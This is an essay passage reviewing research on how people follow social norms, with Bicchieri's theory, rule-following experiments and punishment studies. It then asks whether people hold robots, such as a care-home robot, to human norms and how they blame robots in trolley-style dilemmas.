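A nurse may knock before entering a resident's room because her colleagues do, because she thinks they would disapprove if she didn't, because the manager might reprimand her, or because she cares about the resident. Watching her knock doesn't show which of these motives she has, so researchers have designed experiments that remove most of the motives and then add them back one at a time.

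### Preferences that depend on other people

Many people are willing to follow a norm as long as others follow it too. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built a theory of norms around this willingness. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, counts a rule as a social norm in a population when enough people meet two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to the kind of situation they are in.
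- They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it.

Bicchieri calls the belief about what others do an "empirical expectation" and the belief about what others require a "normative expectation". In effect, these are a person's estimates of a norm's prevalence and demand. Some people comply only if they also believe that others might punish or reward them.

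The second condition separates norms from habits. People brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they think others do. But someone who almost always tells the truth might stop if he discovered that everyone else was lying, even if he had never thought about whether others were honest. Bicchieri thinks people usually comply automatically, without consciously checking their expectations, and become aware of what they expected only when somebody breaks the norm.

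On this definition, a norm can exist even if hardly anybody currently follows it. The members of the night shift, for example, all insist on knocking but seldom knock. For Bicchieri, knocking is still a norm there as long as enough of the staff would knock if they expected their colleagues to. If so, the staff need to see one another knock, since they are already persuaded that it matters.

People's expectations can also be wrong. When researchers interviewed landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Mistakes like this can keep an unpopular norm in place. Bicchieri's example is a community in which most women dislike wearing a veil, but each takes the other women's veils as a sign of religious conviction and so keeps wearing her own. Psychologists call this "pluralistic ignorance".

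An older theory, from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, holds that people absorb their community's values from infancy, until they want to conform and feel guilty or ashamed if they don't. If so, they should follow a norm they have absorbed whatever other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives several reasons to doubt the theory. People pick up new norms easily when they marry or change jobs, and old norms sometimes collapse quickly. In a 1969 study of racial discrimination, people's behaviour depended more on what they believed society wanted than on what they personally thought right. Parsons's theory may fit moral norms better, since many people would refuse to hurt a child even if everyone around them were doing it.

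### A worked example

Bicchieri also gives her theory a mathematical form. Suppose two care assistants share a supply cupboard, and each decides whether to restock what they use. The cupboard is an illustration, but the payoffs are Bicchieri's. If both restock, each gets 2 units of benefit. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one restocks, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. Someone who cares only about these payoffs will never restock, because 4 is better than 2 if the other person restocks, and 1 is better than 0 if the other person doesn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

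Now suppose there is a norm of restocking. When one person keeps the norm and the other breaks it, Bicchieri subtracts a penalty from the payoffs. The penalty is the victim's loss multiplied by a number, *k*, which measures how sensitive a person is to the norm. The victim gets 0 instead of 2, so the loss is 2. An assistant who leaves the restocking to the other therefore gets 4 − 2*k*, which is worse than the 2 from restocking whenever *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is 2, the assistant's payoffs are:

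| | The other restocks | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| I restock | 2 | 0 − (2 × 2) = −4 |
| I do not | 4 − (2 × 2) = 0 | 1 |

The victim's payoff falls too, because Bicchieri assumes that people who are sensitive to a norm dislike suffering a breach as well as committing one. If neither assistant restocks, there is no penalty, since the norm applies only when others restock.

The best choice now depends on what the other assistant will probably do. If the other restocks with probability *p*, restocking is worth 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average and not restocking is worth 1 − *p*. Restocking is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. An assistant who puts the chance at 80% will restock and one who puts it at 60% won't, even though they care equally about the norm. Bicchieri puts the threshold at one half, but with these payoffs it only approaches one half as *k* becomes very large.

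The example shows how a norm can collapse without anybody caring less about it. If a few assistants stop restocking, others lower their estimate of *p*, and those whose estimate falls below their threshold stop too. The theory's weak point is *k*, a person's sensitivity to a norm. Nobody can observe it directly, and a researcher who infers it from behaviour can make the formula fit almost any result. The claim about expectations is easier to test, because an experimenter can change what people believe about others and see whether their behaviour changes.

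### Obeying a pointless rule

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested this and other motives in four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants. They treat conformity with a rule (C) as the product of four motives, whose initials give their framework the name CRISP:

- R is respect for the rule itself, which leads people to follow it whatever others do or think.
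- I stands for incentives, such as the cost of obeying or the risk of a fine.
- S stands for social expectations, meaning beliefs about what others do and approve of.
- P stands for social preferences, or concern for anyone whom a violation would hurt.

In the basic experiment, each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finish line. Participants started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. According to the instructions, participants would earn most by moving as fast as possible, but the rule was to wait for green. Nobody was watching, and going through the red light hurt no one and carried no penalty. Waiting cost participants about half of what they could have earned.

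Even so, 70% of them waited. The figure fell to 58% when people first had to answer two questions about how much they would earn by waiting or not waiting. The drop suggests that many people obey by default and reconsider only when they notice how much money they lose by waiting. The 58% who still waited show that most of those who obeyed had not simply misunderstood the payoffs. In a version with no traffic light, only a grey waiting area and a cross that disappeared, 60% obeyed. So did 60% of a smaller group of students in a laboratory in Nottingham, and other teams have found rates between 53% and 63% in similar tasks.

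People had expectations about the rule even though it was arbitrary. The researchers described the task to people who had not taken part and paid them for accurate guesses. About 90% thought most people would consider breaking the rule inappropriate, and the median guess was that 60% of participants would obey it.

Gächter and colleagues tested whether such expectations matter by asking further participants what they would do in five situations, which ranged from hardly anyone else obeying to nearly everyone obeying. Conformity rose from 28.5% to 56% across that range. When the situations varied in how many people disapproved of violations, conformity rose from 35% to 56%. Bicchieri's theory predicts both increases.

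But participants differed in ways the averages don't show. Around 30% behaved as Bicchieri describes, obeying the rule once enough others obeyed it or disapproved of breaking it. Another 20% or so obeyed in all five situations, and about a third never did. The remaining 15% to 22% gave answers that did not rise consistently with the number of others, which suggests that some were confused or not paying attention. Some of those who gave the same answer five times may have been inattentive too. Still, about a fifth of people seem to obey a rule simply because it is the rule, at least when less than a dollar is at stake, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that all compliance is conditional.

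In the last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added the missing motives one at a time. They promised a dollar to the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule. Then they added a 10% risk, and later a 90% risk, that violators would lose all their earnings from the task. Separate groups of participants said whether they would obey regardless of what others did or thought.

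| Motives in play | Obeyed | Would obey regardless of others |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 55% | 27% |
| A violation cancels a $1 donation | 61% | 39% |
| The same, with a 10% risk of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
| The same, with a 90% risk of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

The weak threat made almost no difference, which makes financial sense because a 10% risk of losing everything costs a violator a tenth of the expected earnings, while waiting costs about half. The strong threat made obedience more profitable and raised it by 16 percentage points, but 22% of people still broke the rule, some presumably gambling on the 10% chance of escaping punishment. Most of the obedience in the final row was already present in the first, where breaking the rule could lead to neither a lost donation nor a fine.

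These results come almost entirely from American online workers recruited between 2014 and 2018, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. Participants may also have obeyed the rule to please the experimenter who gave it. Gächter and colleagues reply that rules are by nature demands on people, and that this is what they set out to study. Their reply is convincing for a rule that a manager announces to new staff, but less so for norms that nobody announced, such as how close to stand to a stranger.

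### Seeing others break a rule

If compliance depends on what people think others do, seeing violations should reduce it. Gächter and colleagues tested this by showing participants the recorded moves of one to six earlier participants before they finished their own turn. Without peers to watch, 77% of people waited for the light at this stage. Seeing others obey barely changed this, but a single violator among two or more peers lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. When none of the six peers waited, 55% of participants still did.

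The effect persisted when participants then did the task once more on their own. Those who had seen only violators were about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule than those who had seen none.

In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 7,033 people, a new task and preregistered predictions. Participants chose between two branches of a Y-shaped path. One branch paid a dollar and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the 50-cent branch. The task involved no waiting or traffic light, so patience and road habits could not explain obedience. Each participant first watched seven earlier participants choose. Of those who saw all seven obey, 60.2% obeyed too, compared with 54.5% of those who saw one of the seven break the rule.

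The researchers also tested whether it mattered who the violator was. They sorted people by whether they saw a well-known photograph of a dress as blue and black or as white and gold. In a pilot study, this was enough to make people favour their own group when dividing money. The researchers expected a violation by a member of the participant's own group to lower compliance more. In groups where everyone saw the dress alike, a violator from the participant's own side lowered compliance by 8 points and one from the other side by 5.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably detect gaps of five to seven points, so it may have missed a small effect of group membership.

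In an earlier donation game by Bicchieri, Dimant and Gächter (2022), good examples did influence participants, but only when they came from people the participants felt close to. Bad examples influenced them regardless of who set them. Examples therefore seem to weaken norms more easily than they strengthen them, at least when people gain from breaking the norm.

In Cialdini's clean parking garage, seeing one man drop a handbill made drivers, if anything, less likely to litter, whereas seeing a lone violator in the Y-shaped path experiment made participants more likely to break the rule. One possible reason is that drivers gained very little by littering, while participants could double their bonus by breaking the rule, and seeing a violator may have reminded them that the money was there to take. The drop in littering in the clean garage may also have been due to chance.

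### Punishment

Sanctions and social pressure typically keep norms in place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. But punishing people takes time and can provoke them, so it is not obvious why anyone would do it for the group's benefit.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this in 2002 with 240 students in Zurich. In groups of four, each student received 20 units of money to keep or put into a common project, which returned 0.4 units to every member for each unit put in. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 units. But a student who kept everything while the others contributed everything got 44, so there was always a reason to hold back. In some rounds, students could afterwards pay one unit to take three away from another member. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two students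 met again, so a punisher could not benefit if the offender later behaved better.

More than four in five students punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than the others. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell over the rounds when it was not. Fehr and Gächter called the behavior "altruistic punishment" because the punishers paid to punish and strangers benefited. They also found that free riders made people angry, so the punishers may not have been thinking of the public good.

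People punish even when they are not the victims. In a 2004 experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, a bystander watched one person decide how much money to share with another. Almost two-thirds of bystanders spent some of their own money to fine a person who shared too little, and the fines were larger when the division was more unequal. But the bystanders could only impose a fine or do nothing, while in everyday life they might comfort the victim, complain to a manager or tell their friends.

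Punishment does not always support cooperation. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on a similar game they had run in 16 cities. In Boston and Melbourne, people rarely punished anyone except free riders. In Athens and Muscat, many also punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had. The researchers called this "antisocial punishment", and some of it looked like revenge for earlier fines. Where it was common, the opportunity to punish did little to raise contributions. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

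Sanctions therefore strengthen a norm mainly where people already agree on what it requires. Where they don't, people may use the same fines to settle private grudges. Punishment will also uphold a bad norm if people share it. For most everyday norms, the sanctions are far milder than a fine. Bicchieri mentions gossip, open criticism and exclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers argue that the main function of norms is to make people accountable in this way, so that others may fairly praise or blame them.

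### Coordination and predictability

Some rules need no enforcement because people gain nothing by breaking them. When two porters push trolleys towards each other along a corridor, neither cares which side they pass on, as long as they both keep right or both keep left. If one porter thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will keep right, keeping right is the better choice. Bicchieri calls such rules *conventions* and distinguishes them from social norms, which people often have a selfish reason to break. With the supply cupboard, each assistant did best by letting the other restock it. The norm made it unattractive to exploit someone who restocks. The assistants then faced much the same problem as the porters, because each had to guess what the other would do.

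Malle argues that norms make conduct predictable, which is a benefit of this kind. A resident who hears a knock knows somebody is about to come in, and a nurse who knocks can expect her to answer or cover herself. Both would have a reason to keep up the practice even if nobody complained about a breach. A rule can also save people from negotiating every time, as when two people who want different things agree to take turns.

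Predictability might also explain why people insist on rules, such as stopping at red lights, even where common sense would allow an exception, as on an empty road. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose that rigid rules protect cooperation when people cannot check one another's excuses. In their mathematical model, people decide whether to contribute to a joint task, and others then decide whether to trust them. Contributing is usually easy, but occasionally someone faces hardship, such as illness, and everyone would be better off if that person were excused. Observers see who contributed but cannot be sure who had a good reason not to.

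Under a flexible norm, people still trust someone who didn't contribute but seems to have had a good excuse. Suppose that contributing normally lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, being trusted later raises it by 2, and a false excuse succeeds 40% of the time. Someone who skips the work then has a 60% chance of losing that trust. People will contribute if they value a future benefit at 0.5 / (0.6 × 2), or about 42%, or more of what it would be worth to them now. Under a rigid norm, failing to contribute always loses trust, so a value of 0.5 / 2, or 25%, is enough. People between 25% and 42% are the opportunists, who contribute under the rigid norm but make excuses under the flexible one.

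The rigid rule also wastes effort. In one case that Lie-Panis and colleagues work through, a person who contributes during hardship loses 2 and gives the others only 0.75, yet the most patient people do it anyway to protect their reputations. The researchers therefore predict flexible norms among family and friends, who trust one another or can check excuses, and rigid ones among strangers and in large institutions. Their argument is mathematical, not experimental, but it fits the care home. A nurse who walks in unannounced can always say she thought the room was empty, and the resident can't check whether that is true. If staff must knock every time, even at rooms they believe are empty, she can't use that excuse.

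### How people learn norms

People have to learn what the norms are before they can follow them, and they start very early. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple new game. A puppet then played it differently. Many of the three-year-olds objected, and some told the puppet that this was not how the game went. The two-year-olds protested less clearly. The children lost nothing from the puppet's mistake, so they seem to have been defending the rule itself.

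Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds infer rules without being taught them. The children saw an adult perform a single action with some objects. The adult did not name the action or suggest that it was the right thing to do, yet the children objected when a puppet did something else. The researchers described the children as "promiscuous" in finding norms. A robot would make a similar mistake if it saw everyone walking upright and concluded that walking upright was obligatory. Adults can correct children, and a false rule about a toy does little harm in the meantime.

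Adults have more evidence to draw on. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence from which a newcomer can infer a norm. The most direct is instruction, through a sign or a spoken rule, and its wording can show how strong the norm is. But few norms appear on signs, and people seldom state them aloud.

Newcomers can also watch what others do. A visitor to a cafeteria, for example, checks whether people clear their own tables. The third kind of evidence is an action's consequences. The queue at the ice-cream stand looks like a norm because waiting is inconvenient, and holding a door open looks like one because it benefits somebody else. This is only a clue, since people also help others out of kindness.

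The fourth kind of evidence is other people's approval or disapproval. A shouted rebuke suggests a stronger norm than a raised eyebrow does. But people disapprove only after someone has broken a norm, so a newcomer sees little disapproval in a well-behaved community. Malle and colleagues point out that designers would most want a machine to learn in such communities.

### Recognising which norms apply

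Knowing many norms helps little unless the right ones come to mind at the right time. Bicchieri suggests that people entering a new situation quickly compare it with others they remember, and that the match brings a norm to mind without deliberate thought. For example, a new care assistant will knock on a resident's door if she sees the room as a bedroom, but may not if she sees it as a hospital ward.

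Malle and colleagues base the idea of automatic recognition partly on a 2003 study by Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis, "The silence of the library". In one of its experiments, people who saw a picture of a library and expected to visit one afterwards spoke more softly. Studies in which a subtle cue is supposed to change behaviour have often failed to replicate. In 2018, more than 20 laboratories repeated another of Dijksterhuis's experiments, in which thinking about professors was supposed to improve people's scores on a general knowledge quiz, and found almost no effect. The library result is therefore weak evidence on its own.

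Malle's own experiments provide more straightforward evidence, because he and his colleagues asked people which norms apply. In the first study in their 2020 paper, they showed each of 80 online participants pictures of four everyday scenes, from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom. Participants had up to a minute per scene to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". The researchers grouped answers that meant the same thing and took the ten most common prescriptions and prohibitions for each scene, which made 80 of each.

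Seventy of the 80 prescriptions appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. People also thought of fewer prohibitions and agreed less about them. Malle and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that prescriptions tell people what to do, while prohibitions only rule actions out. That may explain why more prescriptions were specific to one scene, since what people should do depends on the occasion, whereas many things are wrong almost everywhere.

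In the second study, 100 participants saw one scene at a time with 14 actions. Seven were norms that people in the first study had listed for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. Participants pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed in the scene or, in another version, whether it was prohibited. They accepted more than 90% of the scene's own prescriptions and recognised them much faster than prescriptions from other scenes. They were slower to recognise prohibitions, and no faster when the prohibition belonged to the scene.

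The two studies differ in how specific prescriptions appear to be. In the first, hardly any prescription appeared in more than one scene, but participants in the second accepted about half of the prescriptions that came from other scenes. Evidently, many norms apply in places where nobody thinks to mention them. The first study measured what comes to mind within a minute, and people in a library will think of being quiet before they think of being polite to the staff, although both are expected. Also, only about 20 people answered each question about each scene, so a few answers could decide which norms made the top ten.

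Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any setting it enters, because people there will think of these first and expect the robot to follow them. In a care home, that would mean starting with instructions such as knocking and speaking clearly, but it would be risky to stop there. People shown a picture of a bedroom may not think to type that a visitor must not read the resident's letters or film her dressing, though she would mind either far more than a failure to knock.

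## Whether people hold robots to human norms

A resident who complains that a robot rolled in while she was dressing may think that the robot broke a norm, as a nurse would have done by walking in. She may instead think that it malfunctioned, or that the manager did wrong by sending in a machine that could not knock. The argument for norm-conforming robots depends on people thinking that the robot itself broke a norm, and they do not think this of every machine.

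When a lift's doors close on somebody's arm, that person complains to the owner of the building, even though the lift shares a small space with people and may speak to them. Nothing the lift does looks like a choice, but a robot vacuum cleaner does seem to choose its route. Someone who trips over it may swear at it, though people swear at their cars too. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) describes the view that people deal socially with an AI assistant because it can mimic human intelligence, so swearing at it is not like swearing at a car that has broken down. In this respect, the vacuum cleaner seems closer to the car than to the assistant.

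A guide dog cannot speak, but it works among strangers, makes visible decisions and has a job that everybody recognises. People expect it not to bark in a restaurant, and if it does, they look at its handler. A delivery robot on a pavement is in a similar position, but its handler is somewhere else, so a pedestrian whose way it blocks can direct their annoyance only at the robot. People also make allowances for such robots. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites observations of construction workers and passers-by doing unplanned "accommodation work" for delivery robots.

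A humanoid carer has all of these features. It enters bedrooms, appears to decide when, talks to residents and does part of a nurse's job. If people hold any machine to human norms, they should hold this one to them. The examples also suggest that apparent choice and a social role matter more than speech or shared space, since the lift talks and shares people's space, while the dog makes choices and has a role.

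In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz propose a more demanding test, in which people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have a system of norms and at least one further ability, such as making moral judgements, acting on them or discussing them. They think it is enough for the robot to take in a problem, look for relevant information, weigh it and settle on an action, without free will in any deep sense. They add that blame could regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot could learn from it. By this test, a delivery robot that only stops for obstacles would probably not count as a moral agent.

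### Computers as social actors

According to the "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA) theory, people apply social rules even to machines with far fewer human features than a humanoid carer. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued in the 1990s that people respond socially to computers without thinking about it, even though they know that computers are not people.

In an experiment that Nass and colleagues published in 1994, participants sat at a computer that taught them some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. They then evaluated the computer, some on the same machine and others on a different one. Those who used the same machine rated it higher, as if it would have been rude to criticise the computer to its face. Participants nevertheless denied that they would be polite to a computer.

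Other experiments showed the same pattern. According to *Talking body*, people preferred computers that flattered them and thought better of a computer that researchers had labelled a teammate. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* reports that people cooperated more with a computer on their own colour team and preferred computers that praised other computers to computers that praised themselves.

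People who are polite to a computer are following a norm themselves, but they may not expect the computer to follow one. Their dislike of computers that praised themselves is better evidence that they hold machines to norms, because people also disapprove of one another for boasting. Even so, people can like a boastful computer less without thinking it did wrong.

The theory may also no longer hold for desktop computers, the technology on which it was first tested. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study as directly as possible and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. She suggests that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that the effect was absent in people aged 18 to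 29 but present in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The preprint attributes this to familiarity with computers. But people in their forties have also used computers for most of their lives, so familiarity may not explain the difference. They were in their teens or early twenties when Nass published his results, and the difference could instead come from what each generation first learned to expect of a computer.

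People may still care what robots do despite the failed replication, because a desktop computer does not move through a room and cannot come too close to anyone or walk in on them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects the effect to survive for chatbots, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. But after the failed replication, designers can no longer assume that people will apply a human norm to a robot just because they once applied a different norm to a computer. If novelty explains the old result, people's current feelings about robots may also fade as robots become ordinary.

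Some recent work with robots also counts against the theory. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a test of "social mindfulness", which measures whether people leave others a choice, for example by not taking the only blue pen when several black ones are available. Participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards other people, even after the researchers changed the setting and the objects to suit a robot. The article also cites experiments with money games in which people cooperated more with other people than with robots. It argues that robots in private homes and care homes may already no longer be a new technology.

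People may also develop separate habits for dealing with machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposed extension of CASA, in which people who often use machines replace the social scripts they learned from other people with "human-media" scripts. On that account, a resident might have definite expectations of the robot, but not the same ones she has of a nurse.

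### How close a robot may come

People do seem to apply the human norm of keeping their distance to robots. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall described how people keep different distances from intimates, acquaintances and strangers, and feel uneasy when somebody comes too close. In 2009, Leila Takayama and Caroline Pantofaru tested this by having 30 people walk up to a robot and then let it approach them. People who had experience with pets or robots allowed a smaller gap. When the robot's head pointed at their faces instead of their legs, women wanted it further away, while men accepted it closer.

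The simplest explanation for keeping back from a robot is safety, because it is heavy and might hit someone. A complaint that the robot came too close would then be about a possible malfunction. The effect of the robot's head is harder to explain by safety, because a robot is no more likely to hit someone it is facing. In 2011 Jonathan Mumm and Bilge Mutlu reported a similar result. People who disliked a robot stood further from it when it looked at them more, but people who liked it did not.

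Both results suggest that people respond to a robot's gaze somewhat as they do to a person's. But these were small laboratory experiments with robots most participants had never encountered, and the difference between women and men is based on very few people. The experiments also measured comfort, and someone can feel uncomfortable near a robot without holding it to a human norm.

### The robot in the coal mine

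Moral dilemmas are a more direct test, because researchers can ask people what a robot may do and how much blame it deserves. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published the first such comparison in 2015, based on two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They adapted the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several.

In the version set in a coal mine, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting a switch that could send the train onto a side track. Switching the train would save the four but kill one miner who is working on the side track and cannot hear it coming. Participants said whether switching the train was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had decided, and rated how much blame it deserved.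 Each participant read about only one agent and one decision.

Malle and his colleagues concluded that people expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one miner to save four, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They stated in their article's title that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. Later results support the claim about blame better than the claim about norms.

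Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reexamined the original American data and found that 73.5% of participants would permit the robot to switch the train, while 65.4% would permit the human to. With 127 people, chance could easily produce that gap. In a new American sample, slightly fewer people would let a robot sacrifice one miner (54.8%) than would let a human do so (56.8%). Japanese participants were more willing to permit the robot to act than the human. Of those who read about the switch, 64.7% would permit the robot to act and 54.8% the human. In a harsher version, in which the agent opens a chute and drops a worker onto the track, 50.6% would permit the robot to act and 39.7% the human.

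So Americans seem to hold the robot and the repairman to about the same norm, while Japanese participants give the robot somewhat more freedom to intervene. Judgements of blame differ more consistently. The table shows average blame on a slider from none (0) to the most possible (100). The first three rows come from Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, and the last two from Komatsu and colleagues. Where participants saw pictures, the table gives results for a mechanical-looking robot.

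| Experiment | Human sacrifices one | Robot sacrifices one | Human does nothing | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, switch, with pictures | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| US, chute, text only | 53.0 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| US, chute, with pictures | 49.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| Japan, switch | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Japan and US, chute | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In every row, people blame the human much more for killing one miner than for letting four die, and for the robot this difference is smaller or reversed. In the first three rows, people mostly blame the robot less than the human for killing. In the last two, they blame the robot as much as the human for killing and more for doing nothing. The rows probably differ partly because the researchers counted different participants. Some participants refuse to blame a robot at all and set the slider to zero. Komatsu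 and colleagues left these people out, while the first three rows include them, which lowers the robot's averages.

The effect is also fairly small and does not always appear. It was absent in a further American experiment by Malle and Scheutz, with 941 participants, and in the half of the first experiment in the table where the description said that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner". Komatsu and colleagues found it in Japan but not reliably in their American sample taken alone. They also report that the average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation in a series of studies by Scheutz and Malle with more than 3,000 Americans. In that series, participants blamed the robot and the human differently only when the agent did nothing.

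People blame robots and humans differently even where they hold both to the same norm, so the blame results do not require a special norm for robots. Malle and his collaborators suggest that people can easily imagine why a repairman might be unable to bring himself to kill someone, which gives him an excuse, but find it harder to imagine a robot hesitating for the same reason. A robot in a care home might have a similar problem if it failed to knock, since it would lack the excuse of a nurse who forgets because she is exhausted.

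A robot's appearance may also affect how people blame it. In two of their three experiments, Malle and Scheutz found the unusual pattern of blame only for a robot that looked mechanical. When the picture showed a humanoid robot, people blamed it much as they blamed a human, although the story was identical. This would suggest that people hold a humanoid carer to standards closer to human ones than they would a trolley with a screen. But in the first experiment, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). People also blamed a disembodied "AI" that worked through surveillance cameras much as they blamed a human, which a theory based on human likeness does not predict. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no clear picture of an AI and so judged it by what would be right or wrong in general.

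### Blaming the robot, its maker or its owner

Participants in these experiments also explained their answers in their own words, and some rejected the question. They wrote that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that it only follows its program and any blame belongs to its programmers. These participants are saying that the robot's operator or maker did wrong, or that nobody did.

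People object far more to blaming a robot than to giving it rules. In the chute experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 4.6% of participants who read about a robot objected when explaining what it was permitted to do, while 18.2% objected when explaining how much blame it deserved. Malle and Scheutz found a similar gap. In their three experiments, between 12% and 17% of participants refused to call an artificial agent's decision morally wrong, and between 23% and 36% refused to blame the agent.

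This distinction helps the argument for norm-conforming robots. People need only believe that a robot can follow the rule to demand that it knock, but they must also believe that it could have done otherwise to blame it for not knocking. A resident could therefore demand that the robot knock and still be angry at the manager, rather than the robot, when it doesn't.

In the chute experiment, 16.7% of Japanese participants objected to treating the robot as something one can blame, compared with 23.8% of Americans. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this difference from cultural beliefs about robots. However, the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, and the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, so age or education could also explain it.

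The figures probably overstate how many people would blame a real robot. In the story, the robot "recognizes" the danger and "decides" what to do, so participants were told that it had the capacities in dispute. They were asked how much blame the robot deserved and were not offered its makers as an alternative, so those who held the makers responsible had to say so unprompted. The experiments show that most people can apply a moral norm to a robot that makes choices, but not that people think the robots now on sale make choices.

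In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues ran a more realistic test. Each of 40 students spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, which then misjudged their performance in a game and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held the robot at least partly accountable. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person but more than they would have blamed a vending machine. Most of them, then, treated the mistake as more than a malfunction, although a robot that has just chatted with someone is a favourable case for finding such blame.

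How much a robot appears to act on its own also affects whom people blame. Stedtler and Leventi describe an experiment in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed its human partner. People can therefore see the same error as a malfunction or as the robot's own failing, depending on how they think the robot works. In another experiment they cite, participants instead assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency. The results may conflict because participants understood "agency" and "autonomy" differently, but nobody has settled the question.

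Some scholars think people who blame robots are making a mistake. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, argue that a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. They add that it would be odd to tell a robot to treat you as you deserve. On this view, only the complaints about malfunctions and operators are justified. But Wacquez and colleagues accept that people often project expectations about right conduct onto robots, and can react to a breach much as they would if a person had let them down.

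The argument that robots should follow norms would still hold if people were wrong to blame robots. People can reject a robot they wrongly blame, and any moral duty to prevent unannounced visits would fall on the manager and the manufacturer anyway.

### Norms for robots alone

People may also demand things of robots that they do not demand of one another. One possible example is the greater freedom that Japanese participants gave the robot to sacrifice one miner. However, *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports evidence that people do not always want robots to save the most lives. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, a robot or a human had to choose whom to rescue after an accident, and doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people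 found the same pattern. The earlier coal mine experiments could not have revealed this preference because all five miners were innocent.

Everyday norms that apply only to robots probably matter more in a care home, though researchers have studied them less. Residents might reasonably demand that a robot show when its camera is recording. Nurses have no equivalent norm, because they cannot replay what they see to someone else, so a designer who copied nurses' norms exactly would leave this one out.

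A robot that copies human norms can also copy ones it would be better without. Stedtler and Leventi report that male participants in one study liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but did not like female robots that did the same. In another study, when robots expressed negative emotions, adolescents liked a female robot less and a male robot more. These participants held robots to human norms that require women to be agreeable and obedient. Stedtler and Leventi warn that robots that meet such expectations may strengthen them, because there is some evidence that people carry habits from interacting with robots into how they treat one another.

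## What experiments show when a robot breaks a norm

Even when people hold a robot to a norm, a breach may do little harm. A resident could object to an unannounced visit and still trust the robot as much as before. The argument that robots should follow norms depends on violations doing harm, and researchers have tested whether they do mainly by programming robots to misbehave in laboratories. Most measured harm to the interaction, such as whether people came to dislike the robot, distrust it or ignore its advice. A few looked for harm to the norm itself, which would occur in the care home if nurses stopped knocking after repeatedly seeing the robot enter bedrooms without knocking.

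### Broken norms and plain failures

A robot that brings a resident the right pills but doesn't knock has done its task and broken a norm, whereas one that brings the wrong pills has failed at its task. Manuel Giuliani and colleagues made nearly the same distinction when they classified videos of robots making errors in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (2015). They defined a social norm violation as a departure from the expected course of an encounter or the use of the wrong social signals, and a technical failure as one caused by the robot's technical shortcomings.

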